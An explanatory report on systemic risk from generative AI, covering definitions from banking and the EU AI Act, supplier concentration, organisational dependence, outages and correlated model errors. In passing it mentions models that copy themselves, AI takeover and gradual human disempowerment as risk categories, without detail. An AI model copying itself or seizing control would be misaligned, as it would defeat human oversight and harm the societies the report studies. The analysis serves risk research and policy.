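# Systemic risk from generative AI to economies, democracies and critical infrastructure

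## What makes a technology's risk systemic

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, rather than one part of it, stops working. Economists and lawyers developed the idea for banks, which tend to get into trouble in clusters. Legislators and researchers have since applied it to artificial intelligence, particularly generative AI, which learns patterns from existing data and produces text, code, images or actions on request. Generative AI includes AI agents, which carry out a chain of actions, such as writing and running a program, with little human input. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, put the number of users of general-purpose AI at almost a billion. The number has since passed a billion.

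A model affects an economy only when people put it to use. For example, a bank buys access to it, a programmer connects it to the loan applications, a manager decides how often staff may overrule it, and a regulator sets limits on all of them. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people and organisations that use it and the rules they follow. Its behaviour depends on all of these parts, so the same model can be harmless in one bank and dangerous in another where nobody checks it. Some sociotechnical systems are critical infrastructure, meaning services whose loss quickly endangers society, such as electricity, water, telecoms, payments and health care.

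Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a language model that misreads a carpenter's irregular income as a sign of trouble. The bank turns away a sound borrower, who may lose a workshop as a result, but another bank reads the same application differently and lends. If five banks each wrongly refuse one sound applicant in ten, and their errors are independent, about one sound applicant in 100,000 is refused by all five. If the banks all follow the same rule, one in ten is refused by all five, yet an auditor who examined any one bank would find the same error rate as before.

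Even so, this is a widespread harm more than a breakdown, because the other nine applicants still get credit. The credit system breaks down if the shared rule instead overrates a certain kind of borrower. Every bank then lends too much to the same people, the loans go bad in the same months, and the banks all run short of capital at once and stop lending to anybody, including firms that had nothing to do with the model.

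### From bank failures to the AI Act

In *What Is Systemic Risk*, Kaufman and Scott (2003) gave one of the most cited definitions of systemic risk, the probability of "breakdowns in an entire system" rather than in its parts. A sign of such a breakdown is that most or all of the parts move together. They found people using the term for three different kinds of event. The first is a big shock that hits most of an economy at once. The second is a chain reaction, in which Bank A defaults on Bank B, B's loss exceeds its capital, and B defaults on C. The third is a common shock, which can happen even if no bank owes another anything. One bank fails, and depositors and lenders pull their money out of banks with similar exposures before working out which ones are sound. The faulty lending rule would work mostly as a common shock.

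Kaufman and Scott doubted that much damage had come from domino effects, the popular picture in which one bank's failure brings down others that are owed money. When Continental Illinois, then the seventh-biggest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent to it. The federal deposit insurer protected every creditor, so the failure did not show how far losses would otherwise have spread. Staff of a congressional committee estimated that a loss of sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, would have made 27 of those banks insolvent, and that a loss of ten cents would have made none insolvent. Kaufman and Scott read the US record as showing that trouble spread almost exclusively to banks with the same or similar exposures.

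Researchers disagree about why banks failed in the Great Depression. *Systemic Risk* (Schwarcz, 2008) cites one study that attributes between a third and a half of the failures to contagion and chains of illiquidity, and another that finds most of the banks failed for reasons of their own. Whichever is right, similarity between institutions can be as dangerous as connections between them. An inquiry that only maps who owes money to whom, or who buys software from whom, would miss the danger from similarity.

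The word "breakdown" was also a problem. The Atlanta Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, called Kaufman and Scott's definition probably the best so far but found this term quite vague. It asked whether the run on Northern Rock, a single British bank, had put the financial system at risk of a breakdown. Schwarcz, a law professor writing as the US mortgage crisis spread, specified the consequences. In his working definition, a shock sets off a chain of failures among markets or institutions, or a chain of significant losses to financial institutions, and capital becomes more expensive or harder to obtain as a result. An ordinary market downturn that hurts nearly every investor does not qualify. Economists call that systematic risk, the market risk that investors cannot remove by diversifying. Schwarcz also explained why systemic risk builds up even when people act sensibly.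 Like a herder who keeps cattle off a common pasture and leaves the grass to the neighbours, a firm that limits its own risk-taking bears the full cost, while others get most of the resulting safety.

The European Union wrote a shorter version into law with *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up the European Systemic Risk Board after the financial crisis. Article 2(c) covers disruption in the financial system that could have serious consequences for the EU's internal market and for the real economy, meaning the households and firms outside finance. A 2019 amendment added that this may be the economy of a single member state. Disruption is a lower threshold than breakdown, but the definition still requires that the harm could reach people who depend on the system.

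In the 2024 AI Act, EU legislators gave "systemic risk" a different meaning. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) quotes the definition, Article 3(65), in full. It covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which are models able to perform many kinds of task. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the company that trains a model to the firms that build on it.

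Finance writers located systemic risk in the relations between firms, whereas the EU's AI Act locates it in what a model can do. The harm at issue has also widened from the economy to health, rights and society, and a large enough harm counts even if no system stops working. *Recital 110*, a passage of the Act's preamble that helps courts interpret it, comes closer to the older idea. It mostly lists dangers, from chemical weapons and disinformation to models that copy themselves, but the list includes disruptions of critical sectors and ends with the risk that one event leads to a "chain reaction" affecting up to an entire city, field of activity or community.

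### Four criteria and four levels

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the EU AI Act is wrong to tie systemic risk to a model's capabilities. The Act counts a capability as high-impact if it matches or exceeds those of the most advanced models. On what they see as the prevailing reading, a risk qualifies as systemic only if it is markedly greater in those models than in others. A small, old model installed at every bank would then pose no systemic risk in the legal sense, whatever its effect on lending. A model could also drop out of the category because a competitor released a better one, even if its use had not changed. Hacker and colleagues accept that legislators may want to use a threshold of training computation to limit the Act's duties to a few large models, for instance to spare small companies, but they object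 to writing that policy choice into the definition of the risk.

They propose four criteria in its place, drawn from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. Scale is how much of a system the damage reaches. Collective harm is damage beyond the sum of individual losses. For example, when sound firms can no longer borrow, a town loses employers as well as loans. Irreversibility is a matter of degree, since a bank can correct its rule in an afternoon but cannot reopen the workshops that closed. Complexity covers the links and feedback that let a fault spread in ways nobody could fully predict.

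They also separate four levels at which the failure can arise. The lending example can be made to fit each of them.

| Level | What goes wrong | In lending |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many organisations build on one model and inherit its flaw | Every bank screens applicants with the same model |
| Several models | Different models share training data or design and fail together | Banks use rival models that all overrate the same borrowers |
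| Model and platform | A large platform amplifies a model's output through feedback | A comparison site sends applicants to the quickest approver, and lenders loosen their checks to keep up |
| Model and institution | A model becomes part of how an institution decides | A housing agency treats past refusals as evidence against the next application |

At the platform level, Hacker and colleagues cite the chatbot Grok, which produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X. At the institutional level, they cite predictive policing, where past bias in the records influences where officers go next. A regulator who examined models one at a time would have a fair chance of catching the flaw in the table's top row, but much less chance of catching the others.

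Three of the framework's criteria describe how bad the damage is, and only complexity describes how it spreads, which was central for finance writers. Hacker and colleagues also don't say how much of each criterion is enough. They apply the criteria and conclude that large-scale discrimination, false statements by chatbots and AI's contribution to climate change can all be systemic. Those harms may be grave, but on a generous reading the carpenters whom every bank refuses would count too, even though everyone else could still borrow. A regulator who wanted to know whether the credit system was about to fail would still need another test.

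### When a failure reaches a foundation

The number of people who use a technology is a poor guide to how much a society depends on it. Hundreds of millions of people may ask a chatbot for recipes, but losing it would do little harm. Financial regulators faced the same difficulty in deciding which banks mattered most. Their guidance, which the European Union took up in the preamble to its 2010 Regulation, names size, substitutability (how easily other parts of the system can provide the same service after a failure) and interconnectedness as the key criteria.

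A foundation, whether of an economy, a democracy or a banking system, is something that many other activities rely on, that has few substitutes, and whose failure disables the means of repair. The last condition separates a foundation from a service that is merely important. A city that loses its largest cinema chain can rebuild it with the builders, banks and power supply it still has. A power failure, however, may also shut down the pumps that fuel the repair trucks and the phone masts through which crews get their directions.

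In an economy, payments and credit are a foundation because firms cannot trade without them, and a government needs working banks and tax revenue to finance a rescue. In a democracy, the foundation is shared acceptance of election results. No other procedure can settle who governs, and voters who no longer trust the count have lost their peaceful way of removing whoever damaged it. Among critical infrastructure services, electricity is the clearest example because water, telecoms and hospitals all need it, as do the people who restore power after a failure.

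These tests also show why even a minor fault in AI can be systemic. A modest error in a tool that credit depends on can do more lasting damage than a dramatic failure in an application that people can switch off.

### Where the idea sits in AI safety

Researchers usually classify AI risks by how the harm begins. For years they used two categories, accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added a third, structure, which covers how a technology changes the incentives and circumstances in which people make decisions. Their example is the European railway network of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced generals to mobilise quickly, and either completely or not at all. On one prominent account, which historians still debate, this helped cause the First World War even though every train ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that asking why a slope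 became so steep may be more useful for understanding an avalanche than asking what set it off.

The headings overlap, because an accident can have a structural cause. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an over-sensitive car would look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure at the time to impress a new chief executive. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later essay on the same scheme, acknowledges that a separate class of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries.

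Whether a risk is systemic depends on how far the harm spreads, and harm from any of the three origins can spread that far. The rule that ruins lending may come from an unintentional flaw in a model, from tampering, or from five sensible purchasing decisions by banks that had to keep pace with their rivals.

Some writers use "systemic" more narrowly, for harm that develops gradually and that no single actor causes. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, distinguishes such harms from accidents and misuse and gives falling wages as an example. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the four-level framework, makes a similar distinction within existential risk, the danger of human extinction or of a collapse without recovery. Decisive risk comes from one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a system far more capable than people. Accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that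 interact and weaken a society's ability to recover, until it can no longer absorb a shock it would once have survived. Gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control of institutions, is a closely related idea.

Bales claims that several harms operating together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, which could in principle be tested. For example, a wave of bad loans and a flood of false rumours might together cause a run on banks that could have survived either one. Bales argues only that catastrophe by this route is plausible enough to deserve study, without estimating how likely it is, and deliberately leaves aside how AI might help, for example by strengthening cyber defence.

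The most systematic list of candidates is the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues. They searched three databases, found 1,781 documents, and after removing duplicates and screening the rest kept 86. From these they drew 13 categories of systemic risk:

- control, security and warfare
- democracy, governance, power and information
- economy and environment
- discrimination and fundamental rights
- harms to non-humans
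- irreversible change

Uuk and colleagues also identified 50 sources of risk, including opaque models, unclear responsibility and the speed at which AI operates. They adopted the AI Act's definition, knowing that it differs from the one used in finance, and did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible. Their search terms included "existential risk" and "societal impact", so the list records what academics had worried about by 2024 and mixes dangers to whole systems with harms that are simply large.

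Bengio and colleagues use "systemic" differently, for risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. In their glossary, they trace these risks to changes in behaviour, organisations and social structures "rather than directly from AI capabilities". This is nearly the reverse of the AI Act's definition, as they point out. They discuss jobs and human autonomy as systemic risks but put cyberattacks under malicious use, even though an attack on a power grid could stop a whole system within hours. The older sense from finance avoids such surprising classifications because anyone who calls a risk systemic has to name the system, say what it does, and explain how it would stop doing it.

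### Four grades of evidence

Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, while the case for others, particularly those that depend on future capabilities, rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. This report uses four grades to distinguish such claims.

*Observed* means that the event happened and somebody recorded it, as with the failure of Continental Illinois in 1984 or the Uber crash. The term applies only to the recorded step, so it does not cover the chain of insolvencies that might have followed the bank's failure, which is a calculation.

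*Shown in experiment or simulation* means researchers produced the effect under conditions they chose. Kaufman and Scott report a simulation in which the largest debtor in the US market for overnight loans between banks fails and its creditors lose 40 percent. Only two to six other banks then fail, and together they hold less than 1 percent of all bank assets. The simulation started from the exposures of early 1998, so it is weaker evidence about a market with different exposures.

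*Inferred from analogy* means that a mechanism known from one system should work in another because both share the features that drive it. For example, depositors withdrew their money from banks that resembled a failed one, so customers might abandon AI suppliers that share a flaw. The strength of the inference depends on how similar the two systems are. Depositors could move their money in a day, but a hospital may need months to replace its software.

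A harm is *conjectured* if someone has described a coherent way it could happen, but there is no data on whether the steps would occur. Bales's interacting catastrophe is an example. The grade describes only the evidence, so a conjectured harm may still be both likely and severe.

Most routes to a systemic failure have several steps, and the evidence for each is seldom equally strong. Researchers can observe that five banks have bought the same model and test whether their errors coincide, but they can only infer from earlier banking crises that the resulting losses would stop all lending. The evidence for the whole route should get the grade of its weakest step, however well documented the others are.

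## How economies and governments come to depend on a few AI providers

Generative AI reaches its users through a chain of suppliers. Suppose a bank clerk asks an assistant to summarise a contract. One company sells the assistant, another trained the model inside it, a third runs the data centre, and a fourth designed the chips, which a fifth manufactured. The bank buys from the first company and may not know who the others are. Many companies sell assistants, but far fewer supply the models, data centres and chips behind them.

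### From chips to users

The supply chain for AI chips starts with ASML, a Dutch company that builds the only machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns. Its biggest customers include TSMC in Taiwan, which took about 70 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, according to the research firm TrendForce. Nvidia, which relies on TSMC to make its chips, designed most of the AI chips that data centres bought that year. Most analysts put its share at 80 percent or more.

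These shares follow from the cost of making chips. A factory for the most advanced chips costs around $20 billion whether it makes a thousand chips or a hundred million, so the manufacturer with the most orders has the lowest cost per chip. It also gets the most practice at finding the production steps that ruin chips, which lowers its costs further. Nvidia also has an advantage in software, because programmers have been writing for CUDA, its programming platform, since 2007 and would have to rework much of that code for a rival's chip.

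Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud businesses, which rent out computing power from their data centres. According to Synergy Research Group, the three companies received a little over 60 percent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. Large providers have an advantage because their customers are busy at different times. A toy shop needs the most computing power in December and a tax office in April, so one operator can serve both with less spare capacity than they would need separately.

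Like chipmakers, model providers have lower costs per customer when they have more customers. If a company spends $1 billion on training a model and has a million paying customers, each has to cover $1,000. With ten million customers, each has to cover $100, and the company can cut its price or spend the difference on the next model. Some cloud companies also own part of the model providers they serve. Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Microsoft holds one in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

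By contrast, a few programmers can build an application such as a legal assistant or a customer-service bot in weeks by sending requests to somebody else's model, and thousands of firms have done so. A hospital might choose among twenty such products, but all twenty may run on the same two or three models. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learned in training. A firm that runs such a model on its own servers can keep using it if the developer goes offline, but it still needs the chips.

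### Measuring concentration

Economists often summarise how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in it:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 1 and a market split equally among four firms scores 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. US competition authorities treat a market above 0.18 as highly concentrated.

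Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives shares of web visits to seven chatbots in October 2026, as estimated by the analytics company Similarweb. ChatGPT had 56.6 percent, Google's Gemini 24.7 and Claude 11.7, followed by DeepSeek with 3.5, Grok with 1.9, Perplexity with 0.8 and Microsoft Copilot with 0.7. The calculation is:

0.566² + 0.247² + 0.117² + 0.035² + 0.019² + 0.008² + 0.007² ≈ 0.40

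This is as concentrated as a market of two and a half equal firms. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a simulation study of AI investment advice, gives a much higher figure of 0.66. That figure comes from the web analytics company Statcounter, which put one provider's share of worldwide chatbot use at 80.5 percent in September 2026.

Statcounter counts clicks from chatbots to the million or so websites in its network, not chatbot use, so it misses conversations that end without a click. It also misses Grok, because Grok's links do not identify where the visitor came from. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) gives ChatGPT 76.85 percent of the clicks for April 2026, when its share of web visits was 54.7 percent. Perplexity, a search tool built around links, had 7.7 percent of the clicks but only 1.5 percent of the visits, while Claude had 2.7 percent of the clicks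 and 8.2 percent of the visits.

Even so, 0.66 may not be far off. The marketing firm Graphite added mobile apps to Similarweb's web data and found that ChatGPT had more than 81 percent of sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, while no rival reached 10 percent (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). These shares put the index at about 0.67. By another measure, the app market looks less concentrated. Apptopia, a mobile data company, put ChatGPT at 45.3 percent and Gemini at 25.2 percent early in the year (Fortune, 2026).

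| What the company counts | Period in 2026 | ChatGPT's share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites (Statcounter) | April | 76.9% | 0.61 |
| Clicks to other websites (Statcounter, cited by Kohli) | September | 80.5% | 0.66 |
| Web visits (Similarweb, in Momentic) | October | 56.6% | 0.40 |
| Web and app sessions (Graphite, in EconoTimes) | September | over 81% | about 0.67 |
| App market share (Apptopia, in Fortune) | Early in the year | 45.3% | about 0.3 |

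All of these counts show a highly concentrated market, but they range from the equivalent of one and a half firms to more than three. They also all leave out a good deal. Momentic excludes Meta's assistant and large Chinese ones such as Doubao, and web visits to Copilot are a poor measure of its use inside Microsoft's office software.

For business use, Kohli gives an index of about 0.28, based on three providers receiving 88 percent of companies' spending. The spending estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. Payment records from Ramp, a corporate card and payments company, offer a check from outside the investment world. VentureBeat (2026) reported that in April 2026, 34.4 percent of the more than 50,000 US businesses Ramp tracks paid Anthropic and 32.3 percent paid OpenAI. An index cannot be calculated from these rates, because a firm can pay both companies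 and may spend far more with one than with the other.

In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), found that 16 percent of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8 percent a year earlier. In January, 35.9 percent were paying OpenAI and 19.5 percent Anthropic, so about 39 percent were paying at least one of them. Roughly three in five of those firms paid only one of the two. Kharazian also raised the possibility that firms paying both were only trying out Anthropic and would later settle on one vendor.

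### Use without dependence

A firm whose staff sometimes open a chatbot uses AI, but it depends on AI only if important work would stop without it and nothing else could take over in time. Most surveys measure use, and their results vary widely. About 20 percent of EU enterprises used some form of AI in 2025, up roughly 6.5 percentage points in a year, according to Eurostat figures in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). In the European Central Bank's (ECB) own survey of euro area firms, 70 percent used AI. Only 7 percent reported intensive use, according to PYMNTS's *Only 7% of EU Companies Considered ‘Intensive’ AI Users* (2026). The surveys differ in their questions and in the firms they cover, so the gap between 20 and 70 percent is not evidence of growth.

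The 7 percent figure is a closer measure of dependence, although a firm can use a tool intensively and still be able to do without it. ECB staff also found that significant use was about equally common in small and large firms but twice as common in firms less than five years old, which may never have had a manual procedure to go back to.

Spending is even more uneven. PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reported that the top 1 percent of US businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee in July 2026, more than 600 times as much as the typical company, which spent about $12 at most. The typical company could probably lose its AI supplier without much trouble, unless its bank or software vendor was among the heavy spenders.

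Banks are well ahead of the average firm in adopting generative AI. Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks used it by October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, said that most current uses involved limited autonomy but that AI agents were beginning to take on more discretion, for example in trading strategies. In its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the ECB warned that heavy reliance on a few outside providers increases operational risk for public authorities as well as private firms.

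Figures for governments are older and less complete. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 282 uses of generative AI at eleven agencies in 2024, up from 32 in 2023. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT to federal agencies for a year at $1 per agency. At that price an agency has little reason to compare suppliers. When the year ends, it will have to decide whether to pay full price for a product its staff have spent that year building their work around.

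### How dependence grows

A bank can come to depend on one AI company without its board ever deciding to. Suppose the bank screens loan applications with a language model and starts with twenty loan officers who check the model's work. The model does well, so the bank does not replace officers who leave. Three years later five remain, enough to review unusual cases but not to handle a normal week's applications by hand. They get less practice, and new recruits never learn to judge a self-employed applicant's accounts without the model. The bank drops its paper procedure because it no longer matches the forms. Meanwhile, the bank's programmers have written hundreds of instructions and tests around one model's behavior and connected the model to the customer records through one company's interface.

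Some of the best evidence that relying on AI can erode skills comes from doctors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths on the screen. When doctors worked without the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before the centres adopted it and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The drop is more striking because the doctors were experienced. But the software was not generative AI, and the study was a before-and-after comparison of 1,443 patients, not a randomised trial, so changes in workload or in who came for examination could explain part of the drop.

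*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) found something similar in an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, some of whom had access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse in the following exam, where nobody had AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm, so the loss of skill depends partly on how an organisation sets up the tool. Both studies provide evidence about individuals, and we can only infer from them that a whole bank or ministry would lose its ability to work by hand.

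People can switch AI providers more easily than institutions can. After OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, users took up the slogan "QuitGPT", and Claude's share of the clicks tracked by Statcounter more than doubled in March 2026. Before switching, a bank has to rewrite its instructions for the model, test the new model on old cases and satisfy its own risk department.

Capacity is a further obstacle. If ChatGPT disappeared and all its web visitors moved to the other six chatbots in Momentic's data, those six would have to handle 2.3 times their usual traffic. They could eventually buy enough computing power to do this, but not within a few hours. A contract with a second supplier therefore gives less protection in a large outage, when other customers need the same spare capacity.

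### What outages have shown

Four large failures give an idea of how long such a loss lasts. None of them was an attack.

| Date | What went wrong | Time to recover | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July 2024 | CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update | 78 minutes to withdraw it, days to repair the computers | About 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate |
| 10 June 2025 | A routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network | More than ten hours | ChatGPT and services built on OpenAI's models |
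| 19–20 October 2025 | Amazon Web Services lost the internet address of a database service in Virginia | Under three hours for the database, over fourteen for everything | Snapchat, Lloyds Bank and Britain's tax authority, among many others |
| 18 November 2025 | An oversized file crashed software at Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites | About three hours for most traffic, nearly six for the rest | X, ChatGPT and Claude, among many others |

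CrowdStrike's update did the most lasting damage even though it hit less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Large organisations buy this kind of security software, so the fault affected important systems. Within hours it had disrupted airports, banks and transport networks on several continents, according to Risk & Insurance's *How Interconnected Risk Is Reshaping the Insurance Landscape* (2026). Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Many of the computers could no longer start up, so they could not download the correction, and technicians had to repair them one by one. Losing software that other systems depend on does so much damage because it can also disable the usual means of repair, as it did here.

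At Amazon, two automatic processes that update internet addresses interfered with each other and left the database's address blank. The software could not correct this itself, so engineers fixed it by hand. That took less than three hours, but by then other services had such a backlog that the region needed most of a day to return to normal.

*AI Horizon Scanning* (Cortês, Liddle and colleagues, 2024), a working paper for an engineering standard, uses the CrowdStrike failure to illustrate what an AI-induced incident could do to critical infrastructure. The analogy is good for AI software that runs inside customers' own systems but weaker for a cloud chatbot, because the provider can repair its own servers while customers' computers keep working. The 2025 outages were also short, so they show how many organisations stop at the same moment but provide little evidence about what would happen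 in the second week of a longer one.

Customers have not abandoned unreliable providers. The summary *Latest Ramp AI Index* (2026) reports that Ramp's May 2026 update showed Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in paid business adoption and listed recent outages of Claude among the risks to Anthropic. Customers may have found the outages easy to tolerate, or they may have valued the product too much to leave, which would worry a regulator far more.

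### Suppliers that rivals share

Cloudflare's failure disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time, although OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors and train their models separately. A firm that subscribed to both chatbots as a precaution could have lost access to both.

The insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a study of this problem, on 23 November 2026. They interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists between July and September, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026). They distinguish concentration risk, in which separate products fail because they rely on the same model, cloud or technical service, from correlation risk, in which products keep running but make similar mistakes. Correlated mistakes can occur without a shared supplier and call for different remedies. The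 remedy for concentration risk starts with mapping what each product runs on, because a count of direct suppliers can miss the services they share.

An insurer with modest reserves can cover a thousand firms if their losses are independent, but not if one faulty model leads them all to claim in the same week. The study did not measure how often shared failures happen or what they cost, and nearly three quarters of its interviewees worked for the company that co-wrote it. Business Quarter presents the results as possible exposures, not forecasts of losses. The Cloudflare outage is better evidence that hidden shared suppliers exist.

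### Losing access by decision

A supplier can also withdraw a service on purpose. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, from its email and documents because the European Union had imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days.

Commercial rivalry can have the same effect. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access that Windsurf, a coding tool, had to several Claude models, with less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf's chief executive. OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, was reportedly about to buy Windsurf at the time. The damage was limited because Windsurf could still reach the models through other sellers and its users could choose different models.

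Governments outside the United States have begun to take the possibility seriously. American Banker's *Lagarde sees danger that AI could breed inequality in Europe* reported Lagarde as saying that Europe could no longer be sure of "frictionless access to new technologies developed overseas". Her colleague Philip Lane has pointed out that the euro area pays nearly 250 billion euros a year in royalties to foreign patent-holders, mostly American ones, according to the news site teiss. That sum covers far more than AI, but it shows how much technology the region already imports. Unlike an outage, a deliberate cut-off has no engineers working to end it. A second supplier in the same country may not help, since the same government could order both to stop service.

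### Is there time to adapt?

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the best-known argument that dependence will grow slowly. It distinguishes between the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, the adoption of those products by individuals, and diffusion, in which whole organisations change how they work. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because they had to redesign buildings and production lines around it rather than just replace the steam engine. In safety-critical work, testing and regulation slow adoption and diffusion further. On this view, people will have years to find AI's faults and build protections before it runs a hospital.

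Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people try AI quickly. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI, but one estimate put its share of working hours at only 0.5 to 3.5 percent. Much of the data from 2026 shows the same contrast. The ECB reported that 70 percent of firms use AI but 7 percent use it intensively. Lane likewise described AI spreading rapidly among euro area firms, with limited and uncertain effects on productivity and employment so far. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reported that business spending on AI rose 1.65 percent in October, which would compound to about 22 percent a year, fast growth for an ordinary industry but slow for a revolutionary one.

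Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for signs that AI agents were working around the clock without people. If they were, businesses' use of AI would hold up at weekends. Instead it fell sharply, in the same weekly pattern as their other card spending, and the weekend share was not rising. This supports the view that people still direct most of the work. It is weaker evidence about dependence, because employees who cannot do their jobs without AI would also use it less on their days off.

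Change appears faster by other measures. Eurostat reports that the share of EU enterprises using AI grew by nearly half in one year. According to Anthropic's own index, people handed over whole tasks in 39 percent of task-oriented conversations on Claude's website in August 2025, up from 27 percent in January. Banking, a safety-critical industry with strict supervisors, adopted generative AI sooner than most industries, although in uses with limited autonomy.

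The 2026 data therefore favour Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the average firm. But averages matter less for systemic risk than for productivity. A payment system can fail because a handful of large banks depend on one provider, even if the typical company spends only $12 per employee on AI. Slow diffusion also helps only if organisations use the time to maintain their fallbacks. They can instead lose those fallbacks gradually, as with the loan officers who leave one by one.

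A fault can spread quickly even through a product that was adopted slowly. CrowdStrike took more than a decade to win the customers it had in July 2024, but its faulty update reached millions of their computers in 78 minutes. Similarly, an AI provider that updates its model can, within a day, change the behaviour of every application built on it, including those whose owners took years to decide to buy.

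## Why many users of AI can be wrong at the same time

Banks, investors and employers that rely on similar AI models can make the same mistakes at the same time, even while every service is running normally. Shared mistakes don't cancel out as independent ones tend to. When a hundred people guess the weight of an ox, some guess too high and others too low, so most of the error disappears from the average. But if they have all read the same misprinted weight on a notice, the average is about as wrong as any single guess.

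### How errors add up

Suppose N lenders each estimate how likely borrowers are to repay. Each lender's errors average zero over many borrowers and have variance s, the average squared error. The correlation between two lenders' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The average correlation over all pairs of lenders is r.

The lenders' average error is the sum of their N errors divided by N. The variance of that sum contains N variances of size s. It also contains N(N − 1) covariances, one for each lender paired with each of the others, and these average rs. Dividing by N² gives:

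variance of the average error = [Ns + N(N − 1)rs] / N² = (1 − r)s/N + rs

As more lenders join, the first term shrinks because their separate errors cancel, but the second term, rs, stays the same.

The effective number of decision-makers is how many fully independent ones would show the same variance as the larger, correlated group. A group of n independent lenders has a variance of s/n. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for n gives:

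effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

A hundred users with a correlation of r = 0.5 therefore act like 100/50.5, or about two, independent users. Adding another 900 would raise the figure only from 1.98 to just under 2. The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.1, any number of users act like at most ten independent ones.

Lenders' errors have a correlation of 0.5 if, for example, half the variance of each lender's error comes from a model they all use and the other half comes from the lender's own staff and records. The correlation between two models' errors is therefore only a rough guide to the correlation between the errors of the firms that use them. Careful staff can lower the correlation between firms, and a credit bureau that gives every firm the same faulty records can raise it.

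Statisticians developed an adjustment for correlated answers in surveys, because five people from one household give a pollster less information than five strangers do. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applies it to five language models that classified software. The models' answers had a correlation of about 0.52, so together they provided roughly as much information as 1.6 independent evaluations.

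### How alike the models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that they often make the same mistakes. It used the results of 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from Helm, a set of tests run at Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a harder test from the website Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, 349 models agreed on 42 percent of their shared errors, compared with 13 percent by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

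Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design. If that trend holds, users who each switch to a better model will make fewer mistakes, but they will have a larger share of those mistakes in common.

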